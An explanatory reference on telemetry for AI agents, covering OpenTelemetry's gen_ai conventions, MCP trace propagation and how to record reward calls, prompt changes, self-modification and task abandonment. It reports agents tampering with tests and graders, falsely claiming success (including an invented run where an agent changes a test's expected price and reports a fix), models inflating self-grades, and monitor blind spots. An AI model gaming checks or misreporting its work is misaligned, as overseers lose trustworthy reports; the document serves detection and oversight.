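# Observability and telemetry for AI agents: recording reward calls, prompt changes and self-modification attempts

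## What agent telemetry records

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command, searching the web or sending a message, and uses the result to choose the next one. Agent telemetry is the data an agent produces about its own operation. Operators rarely watch an agent step by step, so most of what they know about a finished task comes from these records. Engineers have collected telemetry from websites and databases for decades, mainly to find slow pages and failing servers. With agents, they also need to know how the work got its score, which instructions were in force, whether the agent tried to change itself, and whether it abandoned its task.

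### The agent, its harness and the loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness, a description now common in the field. The harness is all the software around the model. As *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines it, the harness controls what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored, when checks run and when execution may stop.

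In each pass of the loop, the harness assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's task and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. This is a model call. The model's reply may contain a tool call, a structured request such as "run the test suite". The harness carries out the request, appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call or the harness hits a limit on steps or cost. Mini-SWE-Agent, the smallest system that Barbaste and colleagues examined, does all of this in roughly 100 lines of Python, with a command line as its only tool. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has 43 tools.

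A run is one attempt at one task, from the first instruction until the agent stops. Every prompt and tool call in a run passes through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to record them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists logging and tracing each step among a harness's basic functions. But an agent that can write to the harness's files may also be able to write to the record of its own actions.

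### Telemetry and observability

Most of the vocabulary comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for instrumenting software, which also has conventions for recording agent runs. Its *Observability primer* defines a metric as a number aggregated over a period, such as the error rate per hour, and a log as a timestamped message. A span records the name and timing of a single operation, with further details as attributes. A trace is the tree of spans for one request. For an agent, the root span might cover the whole run, with a span beneath it for each model call and tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for events* defines an event as a named occurrence at an instant, stored as a special kind of log record.

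A transcript is the full text of a run: instructions, model output, tool calls and results. A trace can record the name and duration of every tool call without including any of the model's text, although some writers use the two terms interchangeably. Text can also be lost before it is stored. *Observability for AI agent developers* says that Google Cloud's logging service discards entries above 256 KiB and truncates overlong fields, and it recommends keeping prompts and responses in a separate store.

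Telemetry is the recorded data, and observability is the ability to answer questions from that data, including questions nobody had in mind when they set up the recording. A team that logs the length of every prompt has telemetry, but it cannot find out which runs used last Tuesday's instructions unless it also stores the text of the prompt with each run.

### Four signals

Four kinds of occurrence matter most for judging what an agent did.

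A reward call is one request to a grader, with its input, its caller and the score returned. The grader may be a program, a model or a person. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes a training set-up in which a script runs a project's tests on the agent's finished code and returns pass or fail. A useful record of that call would include the code, the identity of the process that requested the score, and the result. The result alone is weak evidence, because such a script checks only the final files, not how the agent produced them. Averaged over three benchmarks, one Qwen model passed the tests in about 69% of runs, but in 29% of runs it passed and also triggered a monitor for shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. About four in ten of its passes were therefore suspect by that monitor's definition of a shortcut. Reward hacking is the term for getting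 a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

A prompt change is any change to the standing instructions, whoever makes it. For example, a developer might add one line to the instruction file that a coding agent loads at start-up. Small changes can have large effects. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. On one set of 103 problems, changing the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. All the prompts in that comparison forbade changes to the tests, and the strictest also told the model to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. Anyone investigating a run therefore needs the exact prompt wording used in it. They also need the exact tool descriptions and model settings, which *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) counts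 as parts of the harness alongside the prompts.

A self-modification attempt is an agent's attempt to alter its own code, prompt, memory, permissions, grader or logs, for example by editing the script that will score its work. *The Verification Horizon* reports that the Qwen Team reviewed training runs in an environment it had already hardened and found tampering with the evaluation software in 8.25% of them and tampering with the tests in 3.69%. These runs passed 41% and 47% of the time, respectively, against 60% for all runs, so a log of successes would miss many of the attempts. Some self-modification is a product feature. Barbaste and colleagues found agents that maintain their own memory between sessions and one that writes its own "skills", which are files of reusable instructions. The record therefore has to show both what changed and whether the agent had permission to change it.

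Task abandonment means ending or replacing a task before it is done, either openly or while claiming success. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked"; whether it succeeded depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. If it doesn't, the agent has abandoned the task while claiming success. Open abandonment can be what an operator wants. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a way to stop and ask for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on realistic multi-file tasks dropped from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Recording both kinds of abandonment as "task not completed" would penalise agents that are honest about stopping.

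### Why speed, errors and token counts miss them

Conventional monitoring records how long requests take, how many return an error and, for language models, how many tokens they use (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text). *FailureAtlas* (2026) points out that common tools count a request as a success if the server returns a normal status code in good time, whatever the response contains. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe a medical scheduling agent whose user wants to keep an old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old appointment first and then finds no free slot. Every tool call may return a success code, because the fault is in the order of the calls, which an error counter does not measure.

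Such failures are common in the systems researchers have examined. In the multi-agent tests of *MAESTRO* (2026), 75.17% of failures raised no explicit error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at AppWorld, a suite of everyday app tasks that checks the resulting database, and found that false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that announce completion. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one personal-assistant system in daily use, with 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People reading the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the automated checks kept passing during most incidents, and some problems lasted 60 days. None of these figures gives a rate for agents in general. Many of the failures were honest mistakes or infrastructure faults, but a dashboard that can't detect an honest mistake will also miss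 a concealed one.

Simple counts catch some failures. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), a rule that looked for repeated sequences of commands found every task on which Google's Gemini failed to submit an answer in all five attempts, with no false alarms on Claude or GPT-5. The rule misses runs that end normally with a wrong answer. Shorter runs were weakly associated with such failures (a correlation of −0.26), so a fast finish doesn't suggest that the answer is right.

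### One run, three records

Suppose a shop's coding agent receives a bug report that customers who enter a discount code still pay full price. Its standing instructions allow it to add tests but not to change existing ones. The shop grades the agent's work with the project's own test suite.

1. The harness loads the instructions and the bug report and calls the model.
2. The agent reads the pricing code.
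3. It runs the tests. One of 42 fails: the test expects a price of 90 and the code returns 100.
4. It edits the pricing code.
5. It runs the tests again, and the same one fails.
6. It opens the test file and changes the expected price from 90 to 100.
7. It runs the tests again, and all 42 pass.
8. It reports that it has fixed the discount bug and that all tests pass, and stops. The grader runs the suite and returns a pass.

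The last reward call returned the maximum score, but customers still pay full price. Step 6 is a self-modification attempt because the test is part of the grader. In step 8, the agent abandons the task and claims success.

A basic log would record tool names, durations and status codes. It might show a file read, a failed test run, an edit, another failed test run, another edit and then a passing test run. This sequence would look the same whether the agent repaired the code honestly or cheated. A trace with a span for every step adds only structure and timing, unless someone has attached the content of each step.

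The full transcript contains the edit itself, the rule against it and whatever reasoning the model wrote beforehand. Anyone who reads as far as step 6 will find the problem, but a reader who starts from the closing message may miss it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports this weakness in language models used as judges, which take confident closing language as evidence that the work is done. The transcript can also have gaps. If the agent had changed the test by running a script, the transcript would include the command but not necessarily the altered line.

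A file-change record shows how the files differ before and after the run, without relying on the agent's account. In this example, it would list two changed files and show that a 90 in one of them became 100. It would not contain the agent's reasons or the instruction that forbade the edit. An investigator would need the prompt version to find that instruction. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a similar real case, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was explicitly told not to modify the tests but reversed a test's assertion and added a comment to justify the change.

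An edit to a test file is not suspicious in itself. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of changes) add or modify tests, compared with 13% of other commits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), agents edited test files in 445 of 504 steps because the tasks asked for new tests. The kind of edit matters, and *TDFlow* (2025) lists several suspicious kinds: a test that no longer checks the intended behaviour, a test marked "skip", altered test data, and a test runner set to run fewer tests. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* also screened for cases where the agent's version of the tests passed but the project's original tests failed, and found none. In the invented run, that check would catch the edit immediately, because the old test fails on the new code. However, it would wrongly flag a task that legitimately changes what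 the code should do.

### How good is a monitor?

A monitor is a rule, classifier, model or person that reads telemetry and raises alerts. Three ratios describe its errors. In an invented batch of 1,000 runs, 20 are bad.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Good runs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| All runs | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags (16 of 20, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of good runs that it flags (49 of 980, or 5%). Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad (16 of 65, or about 25%). A reviewer will therefore find about three false alarms for every real case, even though the monitor flags only 5% of good runs.

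Precision depends heavily on how common bad runs are. With 200 bad runs in the batch and the same recall and false-positive rate, the monitor would flag 160 bad runs and 40 good ones, and precision would rise to 80%. A crude rule such as "flag every commit that touches a test" can have low precision. If 230 of 1,000 commits touch a test and 20 of those are bad, precision is below 9% even with perfect recall.

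Wang and colleagues report a detector that flagged all 72 faulty runs and none of the 24 clean ones, but they had planted the faults themselves, and three-quarters of the runs were faulty. With only 24 clean runs, the test could easily have missed a true false-positive rate of around 10%. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating. The models detected 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but 42–65% on harder, multi-file tasks.

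They could measure recall because they had built their tasks so that any pass required cheating. The share of passing runs that the monitors flagged on the ordinary versions of the tasks gives only an upper bound on the false-positive rate, because most of the flagged runs that the researchers sampled turned out to be real cheating. In live use, an operator has no such labels. The operator can estimate precision by checking alerts one by one, but estimating recall requires someone to read runs that the monitor didn't flag.

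## OpenTelemetry's conventions for recording agent runs

OpenTelemetry's generative-AI conventions define common names for the data recorded about agent runs, nearly all beginning with `gen_ai`, and rules for when to use them. Without shared names, one team might store the size of a prompt as `tokens_in` and another as `prompt_length`. Their runs would then be hard to compare even if both teams recorded every step, and a monitor written for one team's records would miss the value in the other's. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, OpenTelemetry formed a group in April 2024 to write the conventions. The group started with single calls to a language model and later added agents, tools and evaluation scores.

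### Spans and attributes

The conventions provide four main kinds of span for an agent run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines `create_agent`, for setting up an agent on a remote service, and `invoke_agent`, for giving an agent work. Each model call gets a span named after the operation and the model, such as `chat gpt-4`, and each tool call gets an `execute_tool` span. A later edition of the page separates calls to a remote agent from calls to an agent in the same process, and adds a span for a whole workflow.

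Every attribute on a span has a requirement level. The examples below come from the model-call span in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

| Level | When the software records it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Always | `gen_ai.operation.name`, `gen_ai.provider.name` |
| Conditionally required | When a stated condition holds | `error.type` if the call failed, `gen_ai.request.model` if available |
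| Recommended | Normally, unless there is a reason not to | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` |
| Opt-in | Only if the operator turns it on | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages`, `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.tool.definitions` |

Only two attributes are always required, so a span could comply with the conventions and record little more than that an application made a `chat` request to OpenAI.

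Two of the recommended attributes can help explain why an agent starts behaving differently when nobody has changed its prompt. `gen_ai.request.model` holds the name the application requested, such as `gpt-4`, and `gen_ai.response.model` holds the version that generated the response, such as `gpt-4-0613`. Together they can reveal that the provider has updated the model behind an unchanged name. The recorded provider name is less reliable because several companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so the instrumentation (the code that produces the spans) sometimes records only a best guess at which one is serving the model.

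The input token count should already include tokens that the provider read from its cache, and the output count should already include tokens that the model spent on reasoning. If a call used 100 input tokens and 50 of them came from the cache, the input count is 100, and a dashboard that adds the cached count to it will wrongly report 150. OpenTelemetry also defines metrics, including `gen_ai.client.token.usage` and `gen_ai.client.operation.duration`, according to the monitoring vendor OpenObserve. Metrics are good for tracking spending, but they don't identify which run produced an unusual number.

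### Message content is off by default

Prompts, replies and system instructions are opt-in, so a trace made with the default settings contains none of them. OpenTelemetry leaves them out for privacy, warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. *Gen AI*, its list of all the `gen_ai` fields, has a similar warning for tool arguments and tool results.

When an operator turns on content recording, the messages are recorded as structured data in the order the application sent them to the model. The conventions also let instrumentation offer ways to filter or shorten the text, but they have no field that marks a shortened prompt. A filled-in `gen_ai.input.messages` field therefore may not contain the whole prompt.

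The default makes sense for a company that doesn't want its customers' messages copied into a logging system, but it also removes most of the evidence an investigator would need about an agent's conduct.

### One run as a span tree

The invented run from the previous section shows how much depends on this setting. A shop's coding agent fails to fix a discount bug, changes the failing test so that it passes, and reports success. With content turned on, its trace might look like this:

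```
invoke_agent checkout-helper     gen_ai.agent.version = "4.2"
├─ chat model-a                  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 2100
├─ execute_tool read_file
├─ chat model-a                  gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 3400
├─ execute_tool run_tests
├─ chat model-a
├─ execute_tool edit_file        gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_3"
│                                gen_ai.tool.call.arguments =
│                                  {"path": "pricing.py", ...}
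├─ chat model-a
├─ execute_tool run_tests
├─ chat model-a
├─ execute_tool edit_file        gen_ai.tool.call.id = "call_5"
│                                gen_ai.tool.call.arguments =
│                                  {"path": "test_pricing.py",
│                                   "old": "90", "new": "100"}
├─ chat model-a
├─ execute_tool run_tests
├─ chat model-a                  gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
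└─ event: evaluation result      gen_ai.evaluation.name = "ProjectTests"
                                 gen_ai.evaluation.score.value = 1.0
                                 gen_ai.evaluation.score.label = "pass"
```

The tree has 14 spans: one for the run, seven for model calls and six for tool calls. The input token count grows with the conversation. The evaluation result is an event, attached here to the run's span because the grader scored the whole run.

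Without the tool arguments, the two `edit_file` spans would differ only in timing and call ID, and the trace would be no more informative than the basic log in the previous section.

### Following a call into another service

If the shop's `run_tests` tool is on a different machine, the harness can record that it sent a request and how long the answer took. But the other machine keeps its own records, and nothing in them identifies the agent's run. Trace propagation solves this by sending an identifier with the request.

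The usual format is a World Wide Web Consortium standard called Trace Context. It packs the identifier into one string, `traceparent`, for example:

```
00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
```

The string has four parts, separated by hyphens: the version of the format, the trace ID, the ID of the span that made the call, and a flag for whether the caller is recording this trace. A call then proceeds as follows:

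1. The harness starts a span for the tool call and puts the trace ID and that span's ID into the request.
2. The server starts its own span under the same trace ID and records the harness's span as the parent.
3. If the server queries a database, it passes on the same trace ID, now with its own span ID.
4. Each service sends its spans to storage separately, and the storage system assembles them into one tree.

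This works only if every service looks for the string in the same place. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose development kits have passed 400 million downloads a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, reserves three names in `_meta`, the part of a request that holds metadata: `traceparent`, `tracestate` (extra data for particular tracing systems) and `baggage` (any values the application wants to pass along).

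Some developers already used these names. In the proposal behind the change, Model Context Protocol (2026) argues that they were still worth specifying because most names in `_meta` carry a prefix. A careful developer might therefore have written `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, which would have broken the trace at that point. With the names fixed, Model Context Protocol expects a trace to run from the application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls, and to appear as a single tree.

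Shared identifiers matter more under the new specification because it also abolished sessions. A server may no longer assume that two requests are related because they came over the same connection. One action by an agent can also produce several requests. Under Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a connection breaks while a server is answering, the client has to send the call again with a new request ID. If a server needs a user's confirmation, it returns a request for more input, and the client repeats the original call with the answer. An investigator who only counts requests could conclude that an agent tried to delete a file twice when it tried once and waited for approval.

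Propagation remains optional, and if a server ignores `traceparent`, its spans will be missing from the agent's trace. The specification warns developers not to base security decisions on the names that clients and servers give for themselves, because nothing verifies them. Trace IDs are also unverified labels, so the same caution should apply to them. A customer's email address placed in `baggage` could travel to every outside service that the agent's tools contact.

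The new MCP specification also deprecates the protocol's own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry or, for servers on the same machine as the client, the standard error stream. The old feature will keep working for at least a year, but a server may now send log messages only for requests in which the client asks for them.

### How the standard handles the four signals

The conventions cover **reward calls** best. Four fields hold the evaluation's name, its score, a readable label and an explanation. The label clarifies the score, since a 1 might mean "relevant" under one grader and "not relevant" under another. The example values suggest that the fields are meant mainly for quality ratings of single replies, but the examples also include "pass" and "fail", so the fields can record test suite results too.

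No `gen_ai` field identifies the grader's version, the process that requested the score, or the exact files the grader examined, though this information would expose tampering. In the discount run, the evaluation event correctly records that the project's tests passed, but it doesn't show that the tests had changed since the run began.

**Prompt changes** are harder to reconstruct. `gen_ai.system_instructions` can hold the full text, but only if the application sends its instructions separately from the conversation. Instructions inside the conversation go into `gen_ai.input.messages`, so a search for a changed rule has to cover both. `gen_ai.prompt.name` identifies a prompt by a name such as `analyze-code`, but there is no matching field for the prompt's version. A team could use `gen_ai.agent.version` instead, but the developer supplies that value and the conventions don't require a new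 one when somebody edits the prompt, so two runs labelled "4.2" may have had different instructions. The conventions also define no event that records a prompt edit, its author and its time.

Tool descriptions, which also steer an agent, have their own field. OpenTelemetry at first advised against recording this field by default because it can be large, but now advises this only for the field's optional parts.

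The conventions have no field for self-modification attempts. If an agent edits its grader with an editing tool, the edit will be in `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, among many ordinary edits. If it uses a script instead, the field may contain only the command that runs the script. When the harness blocks an attempt, `error.type` can record that the call failed, but a mistyped file name can also make a call fail. None of the `gen_ai` fields records whether the agent had permission to make the edit.

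The nearest field for recording **task abandonment** is `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons`, which gives the reason the model stopped producing text. The value `stop` normally means that the model reached the end of its reply, and `length` that it hit a limit. An agent can end with `stop` whether it finished the job, admitted defeat or lied about finishing.

### A minimal record for each signal

OpenTelemetry lets applications add their own attributes, which can fill these gaps. The record below was written for this reference and is not part of OpenTelemetry's conventions. The prefix `audit` is arbitrary.

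| Signal | Existing fields to keep | Fields to add |
|---|---|---|
| Reward call | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label` | `audit.grader.hash`, `audit.grader.caller`, `audit.grader.input_hash` |
| Prompt change | `gen_ai.prompt.name`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | On every run: `audit.prompt.hash`. On every edit: `audit.prompt.old_hash`, `audit.prompt.new_hash`, `audit.prompt.changed_by` |
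| Self-modification attempt | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.id`, `error.type` | `audit.change.target`, `audit.change.before_hash`, `audit.change.after_hash`, `audit.change.permitted` |
| Task abandonment | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | `audit.task.stop_cause`, `audit.task.claimed_outcome`, `audit.task.checked_outcome` |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file or a text. Changing a single character gives a different hash, so two runs with the same prompt hash had the same prompt. An operator can record hashes even where privacy rules prevent recording message content. A hash can't be turned back into the text, so the operator should also keep one copy of each prompt and each version of the grader, filed under its hash. Thousands of runs usually share a handful of prompts, so these copies take little storage.

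In the discount run, the harness would hash the grader at the start and again when the grader produced the score, and the two hashes would differ. That alone would not prove cheating, because the shop allows its agent to add new tests, which also changes the hash. The self-modification record would settle whether the agent cheated, because it would show that the contents of an existing test changed and that `audit.change.permitted` was false.

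The abandonment record would contain a claimed outcome of "complete" and a checked outcome of "failed" if someone had run the original tests on the new code. Many tasks have no such check, so their checked outcome should be "unknown". Copying the agent's claim into both fields would hide the false claims that the record is meant to expose. The `audit.task.stop_cause` field records whether the agent chose to stop or reached a limit on steps or cost.

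An agent that can edit the harness could also falsify these fields, which is a reason to do some of the recording outside the agent's process.

### What AgentTrace adds

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that builds on OpenTelemetry to keep a fuller record of an agent's activity, sorted into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers calls to the agent's own functions, the contextual surface covers its dealings with databases, websites and files, and the cognitive surface covers prompts, replies, plans, reflections and any reasoning the model writes out. All three use the same format, which includes a timestamp, a trace ID and a span ID, so a reader can match a passage of reasoning to the action that followed it.

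The package wraps each public function of the agent. The wrapper records the start of a call, runs the original function, and records its completion or error. If a reply contains a marked-off section of reasoning, the wrapper stores that section as a separate event and passes on the rest. The package writes operational and cognitive events to a local file and can also export them as OpenTelemetry spans.

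The main addition is a record of the model's reasoning. OpenTelemetry's list has a field for the number of reasoning tokens but no separate one for their text. In the discount run, a line such as "the test must be wrong, so I'll change it" just before the edit would be valuable evidence. Its absence would prove little, since a model might not write down its reasons and some providers don't return the reasoning.

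AgentTrace is less suited to catching tampering. Its published algorithm stores summaries of a function's arguments and results, and a summary of an edit might leave out the line that matters. By design, a logging failure never stops the agent, so a run can continue with gaps in its record. This is sensible for a shopping assistant but questionable for an agent that can change its own grader. The paper claims low overhead but reports no measurements of it, or of how many problems the logs help people find.

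### What researchers' logging systems leave out

The same gaps recur across the research literature. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) surveys 90 studies published up to August 2026 and compares 16 logging systems on ten yes-or-no criteria. Most of the systems record individual model and tool calls and link them to a run. Records of inputs, outputs, timing and token use are also common.

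Reasoning and permissions are much less so. The survey attributes this to how easily software can observe each kind of information. The harness can easily copy a tool call, but a permission belongs to another system, and a developer has to deliberately link it to the action it allowed. If nobody does so at the time, later analysis can only infer the link.

The survey also finds that systems record exchanges between agents less consistently than the work of a single agent. Logs from both agents need something that links each message sent to the message received. `traceparent` can provide that link only if both agents pass it on.

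The survey's ten criteria include permissions, reasoning and cost, but none of them covers whether a system records scores, versions of the instructions, or whether the agent finished its task. A system could therefore meet all ten and still miss three of the four signals. Researchers seem to have treated the score as something to compute from the logs afterwards rather than an event to record in them.

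### Whether the conventions are stable

Published accounts disagree on whether the conventions are stable. Shah (2026) reported on 22 June, in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, that OpenTelemetry had stabilised them that month. Wang (2026) wrote in a vendor article, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, that they were still in development and had no official release as of 21 August.

OpenTelemetry's own pages support the later account. *Moved* says that the conventions now have their own repository and that the project no longer maintains the old pages. In mid-2026, the new repository's front page listed no releases and had "TODO" where the address of the formal schema should be. The old pages are labelled "Development", and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says the transition plan will be updated before anything becomes stable. Shah also presents `gen_ai.system`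 as part of the standard, although OpenTelemetry has replaced that field with `gen_ai.provider.name`. He may have mistaken the move to a new repository for a declaration of stability.

Operators have to deal with old and new names side by side. OpenTelemetry says that instrumentation built for version 1.36 or earlier of the conventions should keep producing the old names by default, until the operator adds `gen_ai_latest_experimental` to the `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` setting. One service may therefore report `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` while another reports `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` for the same quantity. A monitor that looks for only one of these names will skip the other service's runs without raising an error. Recording the conventions' version with every trace lets operators find such gaps.

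## Reward and accuracy logged during training: two experiments

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A flaw in the grader therefore affects the model's later behavior, and a log of scores alone can show steady improvement while this happens. In one experiment, small models learned to give themselves high marks for poor work, which an independent check exposes. In another, researchers found a difference between models that no check of their answers would have revealed.

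### When manipulating the score pays

Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing what the reward's designers wanted. The word comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, derive a condition under which wireheading always yields more reward.

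They use a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that sees the world only through observations. The agent's reward depends on what it observes, while its designers care about the true state of the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the result rests on three assumptions:

1. One action, the manipulating action, brings an expected reward of 1 whatever the state of the world.
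2. Every action that only works on the task brings an expected reward of at most r, where r is less than 1.
3. The manipulating action is available in every state.

A discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this step's. An agent that manipulates at every step collects 1 + γ + γ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works on the task once and then does the best it can collects at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is lower by at least 1 − r. With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.7, for example, the first agent collects 10 and the second at most 9.7. The difference is positive for every discount factor, so an agent that maximises this reward never chooses the task.

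The proof depends heavily on its assumptions, and it describes the best possible strategy, which a training program may never find. But the assumptions also suggest where an operator can intervene. Suppose that honest work earns a reward of r and undetected manipulation earns 1, and that an audit catches manipulation with probability p and cuts its reward to zero. Manipulation then earns 1 − p on average, which is less than honest work earns once p exceeds 1 − r. The audit has to catch more than 30% of manipulation if honest work earns 0.7, and more than 80% if the task is hard and honest work earns only 0.2.

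### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting then trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: labelling film reviews as positive or negative, answering single-digit arithmetic questions, and writing one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each task had an independent check. For the summaries, this was ROUGE, a score for word overlap with a reference summary. They compared three conditions.

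| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets its reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | The independent check |
| Honest | Yes | The independent check |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Training lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the Honest and Selfgrade conditions, the model wrote an answer and graded it from 0 to 1 in a second step. Both conditions used the same grading prompt, so any extra grade inflation under Selfgrade should come from the reward.

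The clearest result came from Llama's summaries. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Under Selfgrade, reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy was about 0.05. The reward curve alone would have suggested that training had succeeded, even though the model had largely stopped doing the task.

Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the mean self-grade minus mean accuracy. On summaries it was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so more than half of it was present even when a high grade did not increase the model's reward. Some of this inflation may come from using ROUGE to measure accuracy, since a good summary in different words can score far below 1. The difference between the two conditions, about 0.37, is better evidence of the reward's effect.

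On film reviews, inflation under Selfgrade was only about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that ambiguous tasks such as summarising make manipulation more attractive. A simpler explanation may be that a grade can't exceed 1, so inflation can't exceed 1 minus accuracy. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so its inflation would have been only 0.25 even if it had given itself full marks every time. On an easy task, the gap can therefore be small even when the grades have become worthless.

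These models are small, and they manipulated the grade simply by writing a high number. Africa and Ting caution that larger models might not exploit this opportunity, or might do so more subtly. A model that understands how people use its self-grades might also inflate them to influence its deployment, even if the grades don't affect its reward.

### The gap between score and accuracy

Training logs should record the gap between the mean reported score and the mean accuracy measured by an independent check. The following example uses two invented models, each scored on 1,000 answers at two points in training.

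| | Mean reported score | Mean checked accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, step 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Model A, step 400 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Model B, step 400 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A chart of reward alone would show the same rise for both models. A chart of accuracy alone would show B getting worse, but that could have many causes, such as unstable training. The gap between reward and accuracy narrows the search to the scoring, because B's rewards rose as its answers got worse.

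Checking every answer may be impractical, and a random sample is often enough. If an auditor checks 100 of model B's answers and finds 40 correct, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to establish a gap of 0.50 but not to distinguish A's gap of 0.04 from zero. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who check only suspicious answers will overstate the gap for the whole batch.

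Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model gives 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one, the gap over the pair is zero. The log should therefore keep the score and the audit result for each answer so that an investigator can compare them.

### What a reward-call record must hold

The minimal record in the previous section identifies the grader, its caller and its input. To compute the gap, an operator also needs the result of a later audit.

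| Field | Why the gap needs it |
|---|---|
| Caller | Shows whether the model or its harness could have influenced the score |
| Grader version, including the model version if a model did the grading | Separates a change in the agent from a change in the grader |
| Input | Lets the auditor check the same answer |
| Score, with its scale | Supplies the reported side of the gap |
| Audit result, with the auditor's identity, version and date | Supplies the accuracy side |

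The record also needs a run ID and the training step, so that an operator can follow the gap over time. In the self-grading experiment, the grader was the model being trained, so its version changed with every update. If the grader were logged as "Llama-3.1-8B" throughout, an operator would not see from the log that the grader itself was becoming more generous.

Audits may take place days after the original call. The auditor's result should go into a new event linked to that call, because overwriting the original score would erase the evidence of inflation.

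### How training frameworks log rewards

Microsoft's Agent Lightning, a framework for training agents by reinforcement learning, records rewards as trace events. *Agent Lightning* (2025), the paper that introduced it, describes using OpenTelemetry to collect agents' runs for training. In the version before the framework's 2026 rewrite, a developer calls `emit_reward`, which writes a span. Microsoft's *Semantic Conventions* defines a name and a value for each reward, such as "efficiency" and 0.75, and IDs for the run and the attempt. Microsoft's *Using Emitters* explains how to use OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.response.id` field to link a reward to the model reply it scores.

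*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewrite, which uses a simpler store. A central service keeps an append-only list of events for each run. It records every model call automatically, and the agent's program typically reports a single number as the reward at the end. Neither version lists a standard field for the grader's version, the caller or a later audit, although both accept custom data. A caller field would be especially useful here, because the reward comes from the agent's side of the system.

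In such a framework, the mean reward per sample can differ from the mean reward per run. The trainer often splits one run into several training samples, for example when the harness summarises a long conversation, and each sample gets the run's reward. In the coding experiment by He and colleagues, a run produced 2.4 samples on average. Suppose a run with a reward of 1 becomes three samples and a run with a reward of 0 stays whole. The mean reward is then 0.75 per sample but 0.5 per run. An operator who subtracts accuracy per run from reward per sample could find a gap of 0.25 even though the reward was not inflated.

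NVIDIA deliberately keeps rewards out of OpenTelemetry in NeMo Gym, its software for running agents through training tasks. NVIDIA's *Metrics* argues that such telemetry pools numbers from many deployments and lasts only weeks, while experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases keep results for the life of a project. This is a good reason not to rely on a pooled average, but a weaker one against recording individual reward calls, if those records share a run ID with the trace and are kept long enough for an audit.

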